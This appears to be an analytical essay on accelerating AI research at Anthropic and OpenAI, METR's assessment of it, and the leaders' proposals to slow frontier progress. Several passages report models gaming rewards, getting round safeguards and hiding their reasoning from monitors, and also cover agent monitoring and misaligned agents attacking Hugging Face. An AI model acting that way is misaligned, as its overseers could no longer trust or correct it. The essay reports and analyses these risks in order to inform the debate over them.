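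Kwa's argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree. A reply to his post offers another explanation, that when code is easy to produce, a team can test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. In a survey by METR (2026), AI users reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. At Anthropic, staff who answered informal polls in October thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast.

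### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about overall progress comes from an outside investigation by METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks with access to staff, training data and the scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The best estimate from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

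METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that share. On those figures, AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is much less than the growth in code. At that rate, two years of progress would take about 14 months.

The index mainly measures tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually quickly at those. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes the findings harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster.

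Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, each extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, about 60% of what is needed. Like a multiplication factor of 0.6 in Fermi's pile, that would make the total gain 2.5 times the original improvement. METR's figures imply a factor of about 0.4 by the same arithmetic. Both factors are below 1, so neither is enough for the process to sustain itself.

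This suggests that a self-sustaining takeoff had not begun by autumn 2026, but one may still have been close, because Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Could a takeoff begin unnoticed?

People outside the companies could easily have missed the acceleration, because it becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably think progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15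 to 1.3 times for the year.

This change came from many small decisions, as researchers gave AI longer tasks with each more capable model. OpenAI is deliberately working towards an automated AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028. But the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself without anyone choosing the moment, and the companies might recognise that this had happened only afterwards.

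People are also seeing a smaller share of the work. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automatic monitors checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people. This may be a sensible use of their time, but human oversight then depends on the automatic systems correctly identifying which cases people need to see.

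Developers can still halt their work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it further restricted its Astra model, and the computing that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. But they used more computing on other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. A rule that covers one dangerous model may therefore do little to slow a company's research as a whole.

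### How leading builders changed their position

Until 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies mostly argued that they could manage the risks while developing AI quickly. In June of that year, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause only if several leading AI companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was that he thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable and equally misaligned.

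Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines possible legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to make later models more capable. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for capability research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to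 put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had reached a similar view a few days before Amodei's first essay. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted shared "safety bars" that developers would have to meet before continuing, and that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Until those exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Chan and colleagues' paper, published later that month with Pachocki as a co-author, recommends that governments develop ways to limit the pace of automated AI research.

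In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's summary of the report describes two main concerns: reinforcement learning can teach models to game their rewards and get round safeguards, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy monitors. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

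The report's sources were anonymous, and it does not show how common each view was. But Pachocki wrote under his own name that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning, which matches the report's findings.

The employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would not slow AI research, because the companies use their internal models for that research. It would also remove the feedback from ordinary users that OpenAI relied on to catch GPT-4o's flattery. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". One researcher expected models smarter than people to succeed in tricking them.

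### Is a 14-day wait long enough?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of models is far too short. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from losing the ability to stop its AI, which he thinks may be a gross overestimate. Six waits would then delay that moment by 84 days. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

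Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so Häggström favors Anthropic by assuming that no progress happens in that time. The longer wait that Amodei recommends would add between 360 and 540 days over six generations, but Anthropic has not adopted it on its own. Häggström considers this indefensible, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

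Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step. A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. Fourteen days adds about 15% to a three-month generation but almost half to a one-month generation, so the wait could slow a runaway process, somewhat as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile. Fourteen days is still very little time to find a hidden fault in a model. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its own hacking incidents, even though that incident had left a written record.

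### The case against slowing down

Slower progress would delay AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors later learned to cure, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a one-year delay would mean many deaths that AI could have prevented. Those deaths would be a large but limited loss, whereas extinction would also eliminate all later benefits. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction.

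A company that slows down alone may also lose influence to a less careful rival. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to combine a slowdown with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. This worry is a good reason to prefer a shared, verifiable limit, but a weaker reason for a leading company to go as fast as it can, since its own progress puts pressure on everyone else.

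Developers also need strong models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive or act in the world coherently. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. This makes a slowdown more useful now than in 2023. But a developer could use the same reasoning to justify building just one more generation, since a stronger model would always be a better guide to the one after it.

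Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is defence, because people will need capable, aligned AI to secure computer systems and respond to hostile agents. This argument holds only if developers can align those models, and he called for limits because of that same problem.

Others doubt that the danger is real or that governments should respond to it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax", while Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public when it raised the idea of a pause in June, and Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such warnings as a business strategy. Anthropic does have an interest in making its technology sound powerful, so METR's findings are better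 evidence than the company's statements, though METR depended on Anthropic for its data.

### What pacing takes from each side

The proposals are a concession to the theory-first side on an important point, since developers may need to wait even when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic says no incident caused it to postpone its next training run. Pachocki's safety bars would require evidence that the next system would be safe to build, in addition to the lack of known faults that is enough in ordinary iterative design.

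But the evidence would still come mostly from engineering. Amodei wants to use the extra time to test existing models more thoroughly and learn to interpret what happens inside them. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. He says OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise to new situations, and doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Requiring such a theory first would therefore mean stopping for a long time, which neither he nor Amodei proposes.

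Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. More time would help if the main problem is avoidable mistakes by developers, but it would help much less if their tests cannot show how a far more capable system will behave, because they could spend the extra months collecting more of the same inadequate evidence.

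Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. MIRI would instead put the burden of proof on developers, and let them continue only when they could explain why the next system would be safe.
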